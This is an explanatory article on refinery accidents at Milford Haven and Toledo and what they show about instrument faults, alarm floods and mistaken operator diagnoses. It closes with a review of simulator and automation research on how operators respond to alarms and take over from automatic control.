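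Operators learn to check one instrument against another, which works well if both are usually reliable and their faults are independent. But when investigators tested 39 control loops after the accident, they found that 24 (62 per cent) needed attention. If we picked two loops independently from a plant in that condition, there would be a 38 per cent chance that both needed attention. This is not the chance that both would mislead an operator, since a loop that needs attention may still give a usable reading, but it does show that agreement between two gauges was weak evidence that they were right.

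The figure probably overstates the faults in the plant as a whole. The Joint Research Centre describes post-accident tests on instruments whose incorrect behaviour had contributed to the accident, so the tested loops may have been worse than the rest. They are still the relevant loops for explaining what misled the operators. Direction risques chimiques attributes the faults to insufficient inspection and maintenance.

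Readings from the naphtha splitter, further downstream, contradicted the two false readings. Liquid flowing through valve B would have entered the splitter and left as product, but the splitter's level and outflow readings had both fallen to zero. A zero level alone could mean that the column was draining faster than it was filling. With no outflow, however, any liquid entering the column would have raised the level.

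### What an overview would have shown

No display gave an overview of the process and the flows between its parts. The operators had to look up each reading separately, remember it and work out that the readings could not all be true. Direction risques chimiques also criticises the displays for relying on text where colour and brightness would have been easier to take in.

The following figures are invented but follow the pattern of the accident. Suppose 100 cubic metres of liquid enters the debutaniser each hour. The equivalent of 30 should leave at the top as propane and butane, and the other 70 should leave through valve B.

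| Reading on the display | Valve B open | Valve B stuck shut, with false readings |
|---|---|---|
| Flow into debutaniser | 100 m³/h | 100 m³/h |
| Flow out of the top | 30 m³/h | 30 m³/h |
| Flow through valve B | 70 m³/h | 70 m³/h (false) |
| Debutaniser level | Normal | Normal (false) |
| Naphtha splitter level | Normal | 0 |
| Flow out of naphtha splitter | 70 m³/h | 0 |

Operators could not have found the fault by checking the debutaniser alone. The screen showed 100 cubic metres going in, 100 coming out and a steady level, because the false flow reading made the figures balance. The contradiction appeared only in the next column, the splitter, which seemed to receive 70 cubic metres an hour, release none and stay empty. An operator who saw both columns on one display would have had to conclude that liquid was escaping, that the splitter's instruments had failed or that nothing was coming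 through valve B, and someone could then have gone to check the valve.

HSE recommended displays that give an overview of the process and, where appropriate, summarize the mass and volume balances. Marsh adds heat balances. HSE also wanted companies to train operators to make simple balance checks whenever they had trouble with levels or flows. The training matters as much as the display because, as the table shows, a summary calculated for the wrong section of plant could have reassured the crew.

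At nine in the morning, an overview would have left the diagnosis uncertain, because the storm had interrupted flows all over the refinery and could also have emptied the splitter. By noon the storm was a much weaker explanation, because feed had been back for about four hours and the splitter should have refilled long before.

### Alarms every two seconds

The FCCU had about 2,040 configured alarms, of which about 1,775 (87 per cent) were high priority. Under Emerson's target of 5 per cent, only about 100 would have been. Direction risques chimiques reports that the company had no rules for assigning priorities. Because so many alarms had the same priority, an operator could not use it to pick out the most urgent ones.

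Distributed control systems were still fairly new in 1994, and they made alarms easy to add. In *Lessons Learned From 1994 Texaco Refinery Explosion*, a podcast with the director of IChemE's safety centre, Purdum and Kerin (2024) recall that companies responded by putting alarms on almost everything. Many of those alarms required no action from the operator, and logging the events for later study would have been enough.

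One surviving alarm journal lists 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. If the two operators present had divided them equally, each would have had about 129 in 10 minutes, 13 times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. Reading an alarm and deciding what to do about it takes more than a few seconds. Even at five seconds each, the alarms would have taken 23 minutes of work. The operators had just over 21 minutes between them, so they would have had no time left to control the plant.

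Other alarm records did not survive, so nobody knows how many alarms sounded in those last minutes or over the whole morning. The 275 alarms in the journal are a minimum for the period it covers. They also come from the end, when the plant was in its worst condition, so their rate can't be extrapolated to the full four and a half hours.

At 12:56 p.m., 27 minutes before the explosion, an alarm signalled a high liquid level in the flare drum. Apparently neither operator saw it. It was the clearest warning of the day, because the drum was the last vessel that could keep liquid out of the flare line. They probably missed it because of the flood of alarms, although the count of 275 alarms starts about 15 minutes later and does not show how many others were sounding at 12:56.

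By early afternoon the FCCU was in severe trouble, with a column overfilling and a compressor tripping, and that is enough to explain a high rate of alarms at the end. Purdum and Kerin instead attribute the alarm flood to the other units that had been upset and shut down. These may have contributed early in the day. HSE still refers readers of its alarm guidance to the Milford Haven investigation, and industry standards on alarms came later.

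### The pump that no longer emptied the drum

In the original design, which followed a Texaco standard, pumps automatically sent liquid from the flare drum to a waste oil storage tank at about 221 cubic metres an hour. In 1991 the refinery changed the system so that the pumps returned most of the liquid to the drum and sent a small stream, about 7 cubic metres an hour, back into the process. Direction risques chimiques gives the maximum for this stream as 9 cubic metres an hour.

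In normal operation, the new arrangement reduced the loss of hydrocarbons and the cost of reprocessing waste oil, and the company expected it to help the environment. The old route to the tank still existed, but someone had to open a valve by hand to use it.

Direction risques chimiques put the time needed to empty the drum at less than 30 minutes before the change and more than 15 hours after it. With the two pumping rates, this implies that the drum held between about 105 and 110 cubic metres. Taking the upper figure:

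original time to empty = 110 ÷ 221 = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes

time after the change = 110 ÷ 7 = 15.7 hours

Both calculations assume that no more liquid enters the drum. If liquid arrives at 60 cubic metres an hour, the original pumps can remove it as fast as it comes in, but with the modified system the drum gains 53 cubic metres an hour and fills from empty in about two hours.

In the 27 minutes between the drum's alarm and the explosion, the original system could have removed about 99 cubic metres of liquid, nearly a full drum, while the modified one could remove only about three. It isn't certain that the higher rate would have prevented the explosion, because nobody knows how fast liquid was entering the drum that afternoon. But the original system would have started well before 12:56, without anyone having to notice an alarm.

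Seeing the alarm might not have been enough. Operators had no written procedure for when to switch to the old route, and nobody had done it in the three years since the modification. Direction risques chimiques concludes that people had forgotten the option. An operator would have had to read the alarm among hundreds of others, recognise that the normal pumps were far too slow, remember a valve that no one had used and have it opened in time.

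The accounts differ on how far the company studied the change. HSE state that the change went ahead without an assessment of its consequences, and the Joint Research Centre found that no recorded safety assessment was available. Direction risques chimiques mention hazard studies done after the modification, but these did not examine the difference in pumping times in detail and relied on staff to switch over when necessary. The accounts are compatible if the first studies were done after the new system was in place. In either case, the refinery had replaced an automatic safeguard with one that depended on an operator's memory.

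Corrosion had weakened the pipe elbow that broke. The company had inspected the pipe but did not know how weak the elbow was, because none of its measuring points were where the metal was thinnest. Direction risques chimiques judges that the force of the moving liquid would have broken even a sound pipe, so repairing the corrosion would probably not have prevented the break.

### Keeping the unit running

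The operators could have stopped feeding the debutaniser without knowing that valve B was shut. They could have shut down the FCCU because the plant was behaving in ways they could not explain. A column had vented to the flare more than once, and a compressor had tripped. HSE lists the attempts to keep the unit running among the failures that led to the accident.

The operators had reasons to keep the unit running. Shutting down a large unit is demanding, and Purdum and Kerin note that it can be more dangerous than continuing. The crew also believed that the debutaniser was draining, in which case the upset should have passed once the compressor was running steadily. Each restart would have looked like progress towards normal operation. These reasons explain why the operators persisted, but they became weaker as the hours passed. When the debutaniser had to vent for a third time, something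 in the crew's explanation of the upset had to be wrong.

The operators had no clear rule for when to shut down. The Joint Research Centre records that their training for a sustained upset was inadequate, and HSE called for guidance on when to begin a controlled or emergency shutdown. A limit fixed in advance, such as a second venting without a known cause, would have spared them from making that decision during an alarm flood. It would also have stopped production on some days when nothing serious was wrong, so managers have to set such a limit and defend operators who follow it.

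The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and needed another nine to return to full capacity. Marsh gives the cost as $154 million. Texaco and Gulf Oil, which jointly owned the cracking company, pleaded guilty to four charges that HSE brought. According to Process Engineering's *Lightning strike leads to fines* (2000), the court fined them £100,000 each and ordered them to pay £143,700 in costs. Gareth Dykes, who headed the HSE division responsible for the region, said after the case that management had to ensure it had systems "to maintain control under all situations".

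## Have the same errors recurred since alarm systems were reformed?

The same kinds of error have recurred, at least once with fatal results. On 20 September 2022, board operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, sent liquid naphtha, a light, flammable part of crude oil, into a section of the plant they thought could store it. It overflowed into a drum that normally held only fuel gas. Two outside workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, released liquid from the drum onto the ground. The vapour caught fire and killed them.

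After Milford Haven, industry bodies wrote standards for limiting the number of alarms and ranking them by urgency. BP had adopted much of this advice. The company's guidance set the usual limit of 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and alarms in the Toledo control room were ranked by priority.

### The route of the naphtha

The refinery's crude tower separated crude oil by boiling point. Naphtha left the top as vapour, condensed and collected in the overhead drum. From there it could go to storage, the naphtha hydrotreater or the coker gas plant.

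In the coker gas plant, naphtha ran through a tower called the absorber stripper, where it removed sulphur compounds from a stream of gas. The naphtha flowed from the bottom of the tower to the hydrotreater's feed drum. The cleaned gas went to the fuel gas drum, which supplied furnaces and boilers across the refinery. Gas could also reach the fuel gas drum through a bypass pipe, without passing through the tower.

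### A water level of 69 per cent

The trouble began the evening before the fire. Water settled at the bottom of the overhead drum, and naphtha left through a standpipe, an upright pipe that opened above the water. If the water rose to the top of the standpipe, it would flow out with the naphtha.

Water overflowed when the old water gauge read 100 per cent. During a maintenance shutdown in 2022, the refinery fitted a radar gauge with a different calibration, which read 69 per cent at the point of overflow. The refinery told operators about the new gauge but not about the new overflow reading. The CSB found that the gauge had been in service for about six weeks and that the operators were probably unaware of the difference.

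At about 7:10 p.m. on 19 September, a board operator partly closed the drum's water valve to send more water to another crude unit. The water reading climbed until about 11:45 p.m., then levelled off at 69 per cent because the extra water was running into the standpipe. The reading was correct on the gauge's new scale, but anyone who still had the old scale in mind would have misread it as a steady level with almost a third of the range to spare.

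An alarm flood does not explain this first error. The console averaged fewer than 10 alarms an hour on 19 September.

The water reached the absorber stripper and cooled its base, so less vapour rose through the tower and the liquid on its trays dropped to the bottom. The level controller sent this liquid to the hydrotreater's feed drum. The surge raised the pressure in the downstream heat exchangers, and a relief valve opened at about 3:20 a.m.

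After 7 a.m. a second relief valve began opening and closing so rapidly that it shook the pipework. At 7:48 outside operators asked to bypass the affected heat exchanger. The refinery coordinator, who ran the control room, agreed at 7:55, but by then a leak had made the bypass valve too dangerous to reach. At 8:12 a small drain pipe broke off. About 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped, and crews sprayed it with water, which probably kept it from igniting.

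### A bypass that left a path open

The leak forced the operators to shut down the hydrotreater, so naphtha from the coker gas plant had nowhere to go. They closed the naphtha valve into the plant and opened the gas bypass. Staff regarded the plant as "in bypass", but the gas inlet to the absorber stripper was still open. If liquid in the tower rose to that inlet, it could run back through the pipe, into the bypass and on to the fuel gas drum.

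The crude unit kept running, and its naphtha could go only to storage. For much of the early afternoon, the flowmeter on the storage line read 10,000 barrels a day (66 cubic metres an hour), the top of its range, but the true flow was higher. The overhead drum was above its highest alarm limit even with the valve to storage fully or almost fully open. Pressure in the crude tower also exceeded the relief valves' opening pressure 11 times during the day shift.

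Between about 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers discussed shutting down the crude unit or circulating oil through it without fresh feed, but decided against both. One of them drafted an email summarising the meeting but never sent it, and the CSB found no evidence that anyone passed the agreed actions to the night shift.

At 4:56 p.m. a night-shift board operator began to cut off the light crude oil, about a third of the feed, because he wanted less naphtha. A pump automatically replaced it with heavy crude. The abrupt change upset the tower. It lost the circulating flows that cooled it, and a burst of vapour went overhead. In five minutes the level in the overhead drum rose from 47 to 89 per cent.

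### Why the operators did not trace the liquid to the valve they had opened

Two board operators were on duty. One had worked alone at the console for less than a month, and the other, with six years' experience, had come in to help. They feared that liquid from the overhead drum would reach a compressor and shut down another unit. One of them noticed that the hydrotreater's feed drum was only 36 per cent full. "Even though it's down, we can store the feed in there," he recalled thinking about the coker gas plant. At 5:41 p.m. they opened the naphtha valve.

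In their mental model, the naphtha would run through the absorber stripper and into the feed drum. They did not know that the day shift had closed the valve at the bottom of the tower four hours earlier. Even with that valve open, the plan would have gained them little time. The feed drum had at most 39 cubic metres of free space, and naphtha was flowing at more than 124 cubic metres an hour:

time until full = 39 ÷ 124 = 0.31 hours, or 19 minutes

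The naphtha valve stayed open for 83 minutes. Opening it had lowered the level in the overhead drum, so the problem the operators were watching appeared to be solved.

| Time (p.m.) | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 5:41 | Naphtha flows towards the absorber stripper | The overhead drum's level starts to fall |
| 5:53 | The absorber stripper is filling | Two high-level alarms sound for the tower |
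| 6:06 | The tower is about to overflow | A board operator shelves both alarms |
| 6:10 | Naphtha is entering the fuel gas drum | The drum's high-level alarms sound |
| 6:16 | Naphtha covers the range of the drum's gauges | A board operator radios outside operators to check the drum |
| 6:20 | Naphtha reaches a furnace, which emits black smoke | The operators still have the naphtha valve open |
| 6:27 | Naphtha is still flowing into the fuel gas system | The refinery coordinator orders a shutdown |
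| 6:46 | Vapour near the drum ignites | The naphtha valve is still open |
| 7:04 | Fire is coming from the drum's open valves | A board operator recognises the source and closes the valve |

An operator shelved the tower's level alarms, removing them from the active list for a set time, three minutes before the tower overflowed. He may have done this because he had deliberately sent liquid to the tower and expected a high level there.

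The operators had a familiar explanation when liquid appeared in the fuel gas drum, because earlier liquid there had typically been a mixture of water and amine, a chemical that removes hydrogen sulphide from gas. This mixture does not burn. Draining vessels was also a common task. A board operator would report a high level by radio, an outside operator would open a drain, and the level would go down. One board operator told the CSB that the evening's events had seemed a "normal upset".

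The instruments did show evidence of the source. The most frequent alarm in the 75 minutes before the fire was for high flow from the coker gas plant to the fuel gas drum. It sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30, but the CSB found no sign that anyone in the control room acted on it.

The drum's two level gauges also disagreed. The radar gauge showed that liquid had filled its six-foot (1.8-metre) range. The pressure-difference gauge, calibrated for amine solution, stopped at about 67 per cent. With densities relative to water,

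reading when naphtha fills the range = 0.67 ÷ 0.998 = 67 per cent

The mismatch suggested that the drum held naphtha rather than amine solution, but the refinery had no written instructions for identifying the liquid or its source. Because the pressure-difference gauge gave the lower reading, it also did not reach its second, more urgent alarm.

A material balance on the absorber stripper would have shown a large flow of naphtha entering the tower and none leaving through the bottom. No display showed the two flows side by side, although the CSB had recommended such a display to BP after the 2005 Texas City explosion.

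### Draining the drum

The outside operators found the sight glass clear and could not tell at first whether the drum was full or empty. One fully opened the drain to the flare drum. That drain could carry about 65 cubic metres an hour, roughly half of what was flowing in. A second drain, to the oily water sewer, could carry another 103 cubic metres an hour when fully open, but the operator who opened it recalled giving the valve only two or three turns.

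A board operator had told the workers at the drum to drain it as fast as they could. The Morrissey brothers stayed with it while the others left to check another vessel. At about 6:32 the brothers opened two small valves that drained to the ground, one of them on the pressure-difference gauge. This made the gauge read zero, as if the drum had emptied, although the drum was still full. Shortly before 6:39 they removed the cover from a larger maintenance valve and released naphtha through it.

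The night-shift supervisor and others later said they had believed the liquid was amine solution. The supervisor had advised the brothers to have breathing apparatus nearby in case the liquid gave off hydrogen sulphide, and they were wearing it. The CSB concludes only that the brothers may also have believed the liquid was amine. Their use of breathing apparatus is consistent with this, since it would protect them from poisonous gas but not from a fire.

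By 6:39 a gas detector near the drum showed enough vapour to ignite. Its horn sounded outside, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room, where the reading appeared only as a number on a screen. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room knew about the release to the ground. The wind shifted as a rainstorm approached and probably carried the vapour to the crude unit's furnace.

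### The alarm record

On ordinary days, the alarm system worked much as the reformers intended. In January 2022 the console averaged about five alarms an hour, and 0.18 per cent of 10-minute periods had more than 10 alarms. The industry standard recommends keeping that monthly share below about 1 per cent. The CSB criticises the measure because a monthly figure can hide one very bad day.

On 20 September alarms averaged 254.5 an hour, and more than 10 sounded in 69 per cent of the day's 10-minute periods. The system recorded 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. From the start of the night shift until the fire, it recorded between 24 and 281 alarms in every 10-minute period.

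The fuel gas drum's alarm was colour-coded as high priority, but a board operator took about seven minutes to respond, and the console received 55 alarms in that time. The CSB concludes that the flood of alarms probably delayed the response and kept the operators from working out where the liquid was coming from.

Missing the chance to find the source probably mattered more than the delay. A call at 6:10 would have brought outside operators to the drum sooner, but the drain to the flare drum could not keep up with the inflow. Closing the naphtha valve at 6:10 would have cut off the supply ten minutes before naphtha reached the furnaces.

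Between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. the console received 765 alarms, and six that kept repeating accounted for 47 per cent of them. Silencing all six would still have left about 54 alarms every 10 minutes, or 27 for each board operator. One of the six was the high-flow alarm that could have led the operators to the source.

### The same drum in 2019

Naphtha had overflowed into the fuel gas drum by the same route on 13 November 2019. A boiler tripped during a cold spell and the refinery lost steam. The only pump available to empty the overhead drum ran on steam, so the drum's level rose. A board operator opened the same naphtha valve 80 to 100 per cent, and the absorber stripper overflowed through the bypass. The fuel gas drum's radar gauge read 100 per cent while the other gauge stuck at about 65 per cent.

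This time the operators cut off the naphtha before it reached the furnaces. They drained the drum to the flare drum and the sewer, and nobody was hurt.

The valve at the bottom of the absorber stripper was open in 2019. The CSB infers that the tower would probably have overflowed in 2022 even if the day shift had left that valve open, though more slowly. The comparison is imperfect because in 2019 ice-like solids had blocked equipment downstream, which raised the pressure the tower had to drain against.

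BP's investigators noted in their first report that the gauges disagreed. They then asked a series of "why" questions that led them to the frozen equipment, and both of their recommendations concerned that equipment. They recommended nothing to stop naphtha from overflowing through the bypass.

A February 2020 hazard review of the coker gas plant could have corrected this omission, but the team did not consider an overflow because the fuel gas drum belonged to the crude unit's review. The refinery had completed that review eight months before the overflow happened. The danger came from the connection between the two units, and each review covered only one of them.

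The original plans for the refinery's coker gas plant included an automatic control that would close the naphtha valve when the liquid level in the absorber stripper was too high. In 2016 a design team removed it because it judged that the tower's relief valves gave enough protection. The control would have closed the valve in both 2019 and 2022 without anyone having to work out where the liquid was going.

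### Other overflows and the question of frequency

Some tanks overflow without any alarm sounding. At the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, a tank's level gauge stuck on 11 December 2005 while petrol was still flowing in. The screen showed a steady level, and the alarms that depended on the gauge did not sound. A separate high-level switch also failed to stop the flow, so the tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. The operators needed a second, working measurement, and reducing the number of alarms would not have helped them.

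Two days later, a distillation tower overfilled during start-up at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. A newly installed level transmitter had failed, and the tower's outlet valve was closed. Liquid filled a flare drum and entered the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces. BP already knew of this danger. One of its safety booklets describes a 1984 upset at a Singapore refinery that sent liquid into the fuel gas system, where an explosion occurred as workers tried to drain it.

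These cases show that operators still lose track of liquid in plants with modern controls and written alarm standards. They don't show how often this happens, because public investigators mostly study accidents that kill people or cause great damage. Nobody counts the upsets in which an operator misread the process but corrected the mistake in time. The 2019 overflow at Toledo caused no injuries, and the CSB described it publicly only after a similar overflow led to two deaths.

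After the Texas City explosion, ExxonMobil assessed about 500 pressure vessels and found that 30 per cent, or about 150, needed further measures to reduce the risk of overfilling. This figure covers only one company and does not show how many vessels overfilled or how often operators misread their levels.

A few accidents cannot show whether the alarm reforms made such errors rarer. Suppose investigators found four accidents of this kind in the decade before a reform and two in the decade after. If the underlying rate had not changed, at least four of the six would still fall in the first decade about 34 per cent of the time. A convincing comparison would need many more cases, including near misses, and a record of the plants' operating hours.

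## What do experiments show about alarms, attention and mistaken diagnoses?

Accident investigators have to infer what an operator noticed and believed. In a simulator, researchers can choose the fault, record what operators do and give several crews the same readings. These experiments support much of what investigators concluded about mistaken diagnoses. The evidence for the usual limit on alarms is weaker than its wide use suggests.

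### Where the limit of 10 alarms came from

The limit of 10 alarms in 10 minutes comes from a guide that the equipment users' association, EEMUA, first published in 1999, following a survey of chemical plants and power stations for HSE. The guide's fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) presents the survey results and warns that a poor alarm system can cause operators to miss critical events. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the full report found that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread in industry. An interim paper, *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997), describes the project as a survey of best practice, so the surveyed plants may have been better than average.

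*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports that the survey found an average of about five alarms in 10 minutes. The 1999 guide set a target of less than one in 10 minutes during steady operation. The figure of 10 applied to the first 10 minutes after a major upset.

Some engineers doubted the second figure, and companies complained that the guide did not say how large or complicated a unit it had in mind. In 2004 Reising and two other colleagues tested it with two modelling analyses for the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a research group of oil and chemical companies and the control-system maker Honeywell. They used video recordings of operators handling upsets in realistic training simulators. From the time each kind of response took, and how often operators made it, they estimated that an alarm needed 49 seconds on average. Earlier research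 on workload had advised against filling more than 80 per cent of a person's time. Together these figures give

alarms in 10 minutes = 0.8 × 600 seconds ÷ 49 seconds = 9.8

So the industry agreed on the limit before a model built on measured times supported it. The calculation shows how many alarms fit into 10 minutes, not the rate at which operators begin to make mistakes. The result is also sensitive to the average time per alarm, and the limit would be 16 at 30 seconds an alarm and five at 90 seconds. According to the guide, even fewer than 10 alarms may be difficult to handle if several need a complicated response.

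People may also work faster under pressure. Murray (2014) estimated in *Modeling Operators' Emergency Response Time for Chemical Processing Operations* that emergency responses were about a third faster than normal ones. This doesn't justify shortening the 49 seconds, because the operators in the videos were already dealing with upsets.

Alarm rates in the accidents exceeded even a generous limit. At Toledo, 55 alarms reached the console in the seven minutes before a board operator responded to the fuel gas drum. At 49 seconds each, handling them one by one would have taken 45 minutes of work, or more than 22 minutes for each of the two operators. According to EEMUA's guide, operators will very probably stop using the alarm system altogether if an upset produces more than 100 alarms in 10 minutes.

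Reising and Montgomery then compared 37 real consoles with the guide, each covering the part of a plant that one board operator normally runs. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per 10 minutes, and about a third met the target for steady operation. Alarm rates were much higher after upsets. Twenty-four consoles had at least one 10-minute period with more than 100 alarms, and only two never exceeded 20, possibly because they had no serious upset during the study. The companies also admitted that they had mostly supplied data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole was probably further from the target. Nine years later, *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* (Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues, 2014) still described alarm floods as a significant problem.

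The number of alarms is only one influence on how people respond. In simulator tests for the NRC, nuclear plant operators usually acted within the time that a draft design standard allowed. They were not consistently faster in more serious events, and more experienced crews were only slightly faster. Limited data on omitted actions gave an error rate above 5 per cent, the same order of magnitude as HSE's estimate that operators fail to respond correctly to one alarm in 10.

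### Crews and their first explanation

In the 1980s David Woods and his colleagues at the reactor maker Westinghouse began to model how operators decide what is wrong. *Modeling Human Intention Formation* (Woods, Roth and Pople, 1987) describes a computer simulation of how people decide what to do during a nuclear emergency. The researchers later tested the program and crews of training instructors on the same two versions of a leak. Both used the same evidence and followed the same line of reasoning, but the program detected disturbances sooner and traced their consequences more thoroughly.

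The instructors did most of their diagnosis when they had time to spare from the written emergency procedures. If the same is true in refineries, an alarm flood does harm beyond the alarms that operators miss. A busy operator can handle every task competently and still never get the few minutes needed to ask whether the tasks make sense together.

The first study tested training instructors rather than ordinary operators, and used only one type of event. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, therefore tested working crews at two nuclear plants during their regular retraining. Up to 11 crews of four or five people at each plant faced two emergencies, which gave 38 cases. The researchers filmed the crews and studied what they said and did beyond the steps in the procedures.

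One of the emergencies resembled Three Mile Island. The steam generators lost their feedwater, and a relief valve on the pressurizer was leaking. As the crew tried to restore cooling, the water in the primary loop cooled and shrank, which lowered the pressure. A leak also lowers the pressure, so the crew had to notice that the pressure was falling further than the cooling could explain. The procedures did not help the crew find the leak.

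Most crews found the leak, but two crews that had to decide whether to start emergency water injection at first attributed the symptoms to the cooling and left the injection off while the valve was leaking. The cooling did explain some of the symptoms, but both crews used it to explain all of them. The operators at Three Mile Island reasoned similarly when they attributed the hot drain pipe to the relief valve's brief opening at the start of the accident.

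In each of the four scenarios (two versions of two emergencies), at least one crew had trouble identifying the source of the problem and taking the right action. Roth and colleagues reported that about 10 per cent of crews had this trouble. If that means four cases out of 38, and we treat the cases as independent, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3 and 25 per cent. The figure may also include crews that never formed a clear explanation, so it doesn't measure fixation alone. The crews that did well tended to notice more symptoms, look for reasons behind unexpected ones and seek one explanation for them all.

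The same study found that crews were reluctant to act without a definite rule. In one version, the procedure allowed them to start a safety system if conditions "degraded", but most did not realise that the choice was theirs. The majority let the plant get worse until it reached a limit for which the procedure gave more explicit instructions. The operators at Milford Haven had no such limit, which helps explain why they kept the unit running.

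### When keeping the first explanation is reasonable

An operator who abandoned an explanation at the first contrary reading would chase a great many broken gauges. How far one reading should reduce confidence depends on how often instruments give false readings. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading if the explanation is right ÷ chance of the reading if it is wrong)

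Suppose an operator is 95 per cent sure (odds of 19 to 1) that a column is draining, and then a gauge contradicts this. The gauge would give this reading 90 per cent of the time if the outlet were blocked, but only if the gauge were faulty if the column were draining. The table shows how sure the operator should be after one, two and three such independent readings.

| Contrary readings | False reading 1 time in 100 | False reading 1 time in 5 |
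|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| One | 17% | 81% |
| Two | 0.2% | 48% |
| Three | Less than 0.1% | 17% |

When gauges are well maintained, a single reading that contradicts an operator's belief that the column is draining should be enough to change the operator's mind. In a plant where one reading in five is false, an operator who sees that reading and keeps the belief is reasoning correctly. After Milford Haven, investigators found that 24 of the 39 control loops they tested needed attention, so the crew's situation may have been closer to the second case. Poor maintenance therefore gives operators good reason to ignore even the instruments that work.

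Three contrary readings should change the operator's mind even in the badly maintained plant. The operator goes wrong by dismissing the first as a fault and then judging the second as if confidence were still 95 per cent. An operator who does this can explain away any number of readings, with a plausible reason each time. The mistake is easy to make when the readings arrive an hour apart, between other jobs. People who come in later see them all at once, and at Three Mile Island people new to the problem worked out that the valve was open.

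The calculation also requires the false readings to be independent. A thunderstorm or a deliberate cooling of the reactor can produce several odd readings together, which are much weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Sometimes a reading is almost equally likely under both explanations, as a moderately hot drain pipe was at Three Mile Island.

Readers of an accident report already know which readings were true and see them listed together. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, discuss this problem as hindsight bias and contrast it with local rationality, the idea that people's decisions make sense given what they knew and were attending to at the time. Simulator studies partly avoid the bias because several crews face the same fault and some solve it. If nine crews in ten find a leak, the evidence was usable, and researchers can fairly ask what the tenth did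 differently.

### Taking over from automation

A board operator who runs a process by hand learns its state from the way it responds. When an automatic controller runs the process, the operator has to learn its state by watching. As a result, operators are slower or less accurate when automation fails and they have to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies written rules, and varied how much control the participants kept. When the expert system failed, participants who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. Those who had kept more control were more aware. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of lower awareness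 was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

The experiments measure situation awareness, which Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. To test it directly, researchers usually freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask operators questions whose answers can be checked against the simulation's data. At Toledo, the questions for the three levels might have been "What is the level in the absorber stripper?", "Is liquid leaving the tower?" and "When will it overflow?" An operator could have answered the first correctly and the other two wrongly.

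Some researchers use questionnaires in which people rate their own awareness. These are less useful for studying mistaken diagnoses, since an operator who is confidently wrong will give a high rating. Other researchers infer a loss of awareness from errors, such as following bad advice from an automated aid. This risks circular reasoning if they then use the loss of awareness to explain the same errors.

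A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Few reported ordinary effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
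| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work but made the return to manual control worse. The result for workload is on the border of statistical significance. Tau is a rank correlation, so it measures only how consistent the order is, and a value of −0.34 could correspond to a delay of two seconds or two minutes. The analysts scored every statistically insignificant difference as a tie, which may have hidden real effects in small experiments.

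The damage seemed much greater when automation chose actions instead of only analysing information. For experiments that crossed this line, the tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. An ordinary control loop is well past the line, since it decides how far to open the valve and opens it. However, only two of these experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of them, and two of its authors also worked on the meta-analysis. The result needs independent confirmation before anyone uses it to design a control room.

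Individual experiments also disagree. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people recovered less well from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. But across all the levels of automation tested, the correlation (tau) between level of automation and recovery was close to zero, and higher automation went with better situation awareness and a heavier workload. The effects of automation may depend more on which part of the job is automated than on how much of it is.

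Eye tracking can show where people look while automation is working, without interrupting them. Much of this research concerns cars. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often with automation on, while others did not. Gaze is an incomplete measure for a control room. The operators at Three Mile Island looked at the pressurizer level repeatedly and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

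### From the simulator to a night shift

Of the 18 experiments on degrees of automation, 14 tested students, one tested Air Force personnel new to the task, and three tested aviation experts, including pilots and air traffic controllers. None tested refinery operators. The analysts found that expertise made no difference to the pattern, but three experiments are too few to establish this. Experienced board operators know what a column normally does, which should make recovery easier, but they can also be misled by familiar explanations, as the crew at Toledo was.

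Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic objection: they doubt that experiments on simple tasks can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace, because they believe that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They would prefer to derive design principles from observations of complex work. Their objection is strongest against precise recommendations about how much to automate. The laboratory results and the accidents both fit the general finding that people perform badly when they take over from automation they have only watched, and it is hard to see why this would change in a larger plant.

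Studies of professional crews in full simulators are closer to real work, but they are small. One experiment for the NRC used eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland and five scenarios, two of them with a steam generator's relief valve stuck open. If one crew in 10 would make a particular mistake in a given scenario, there is a 43 per cent chance that none of the eight would make it.

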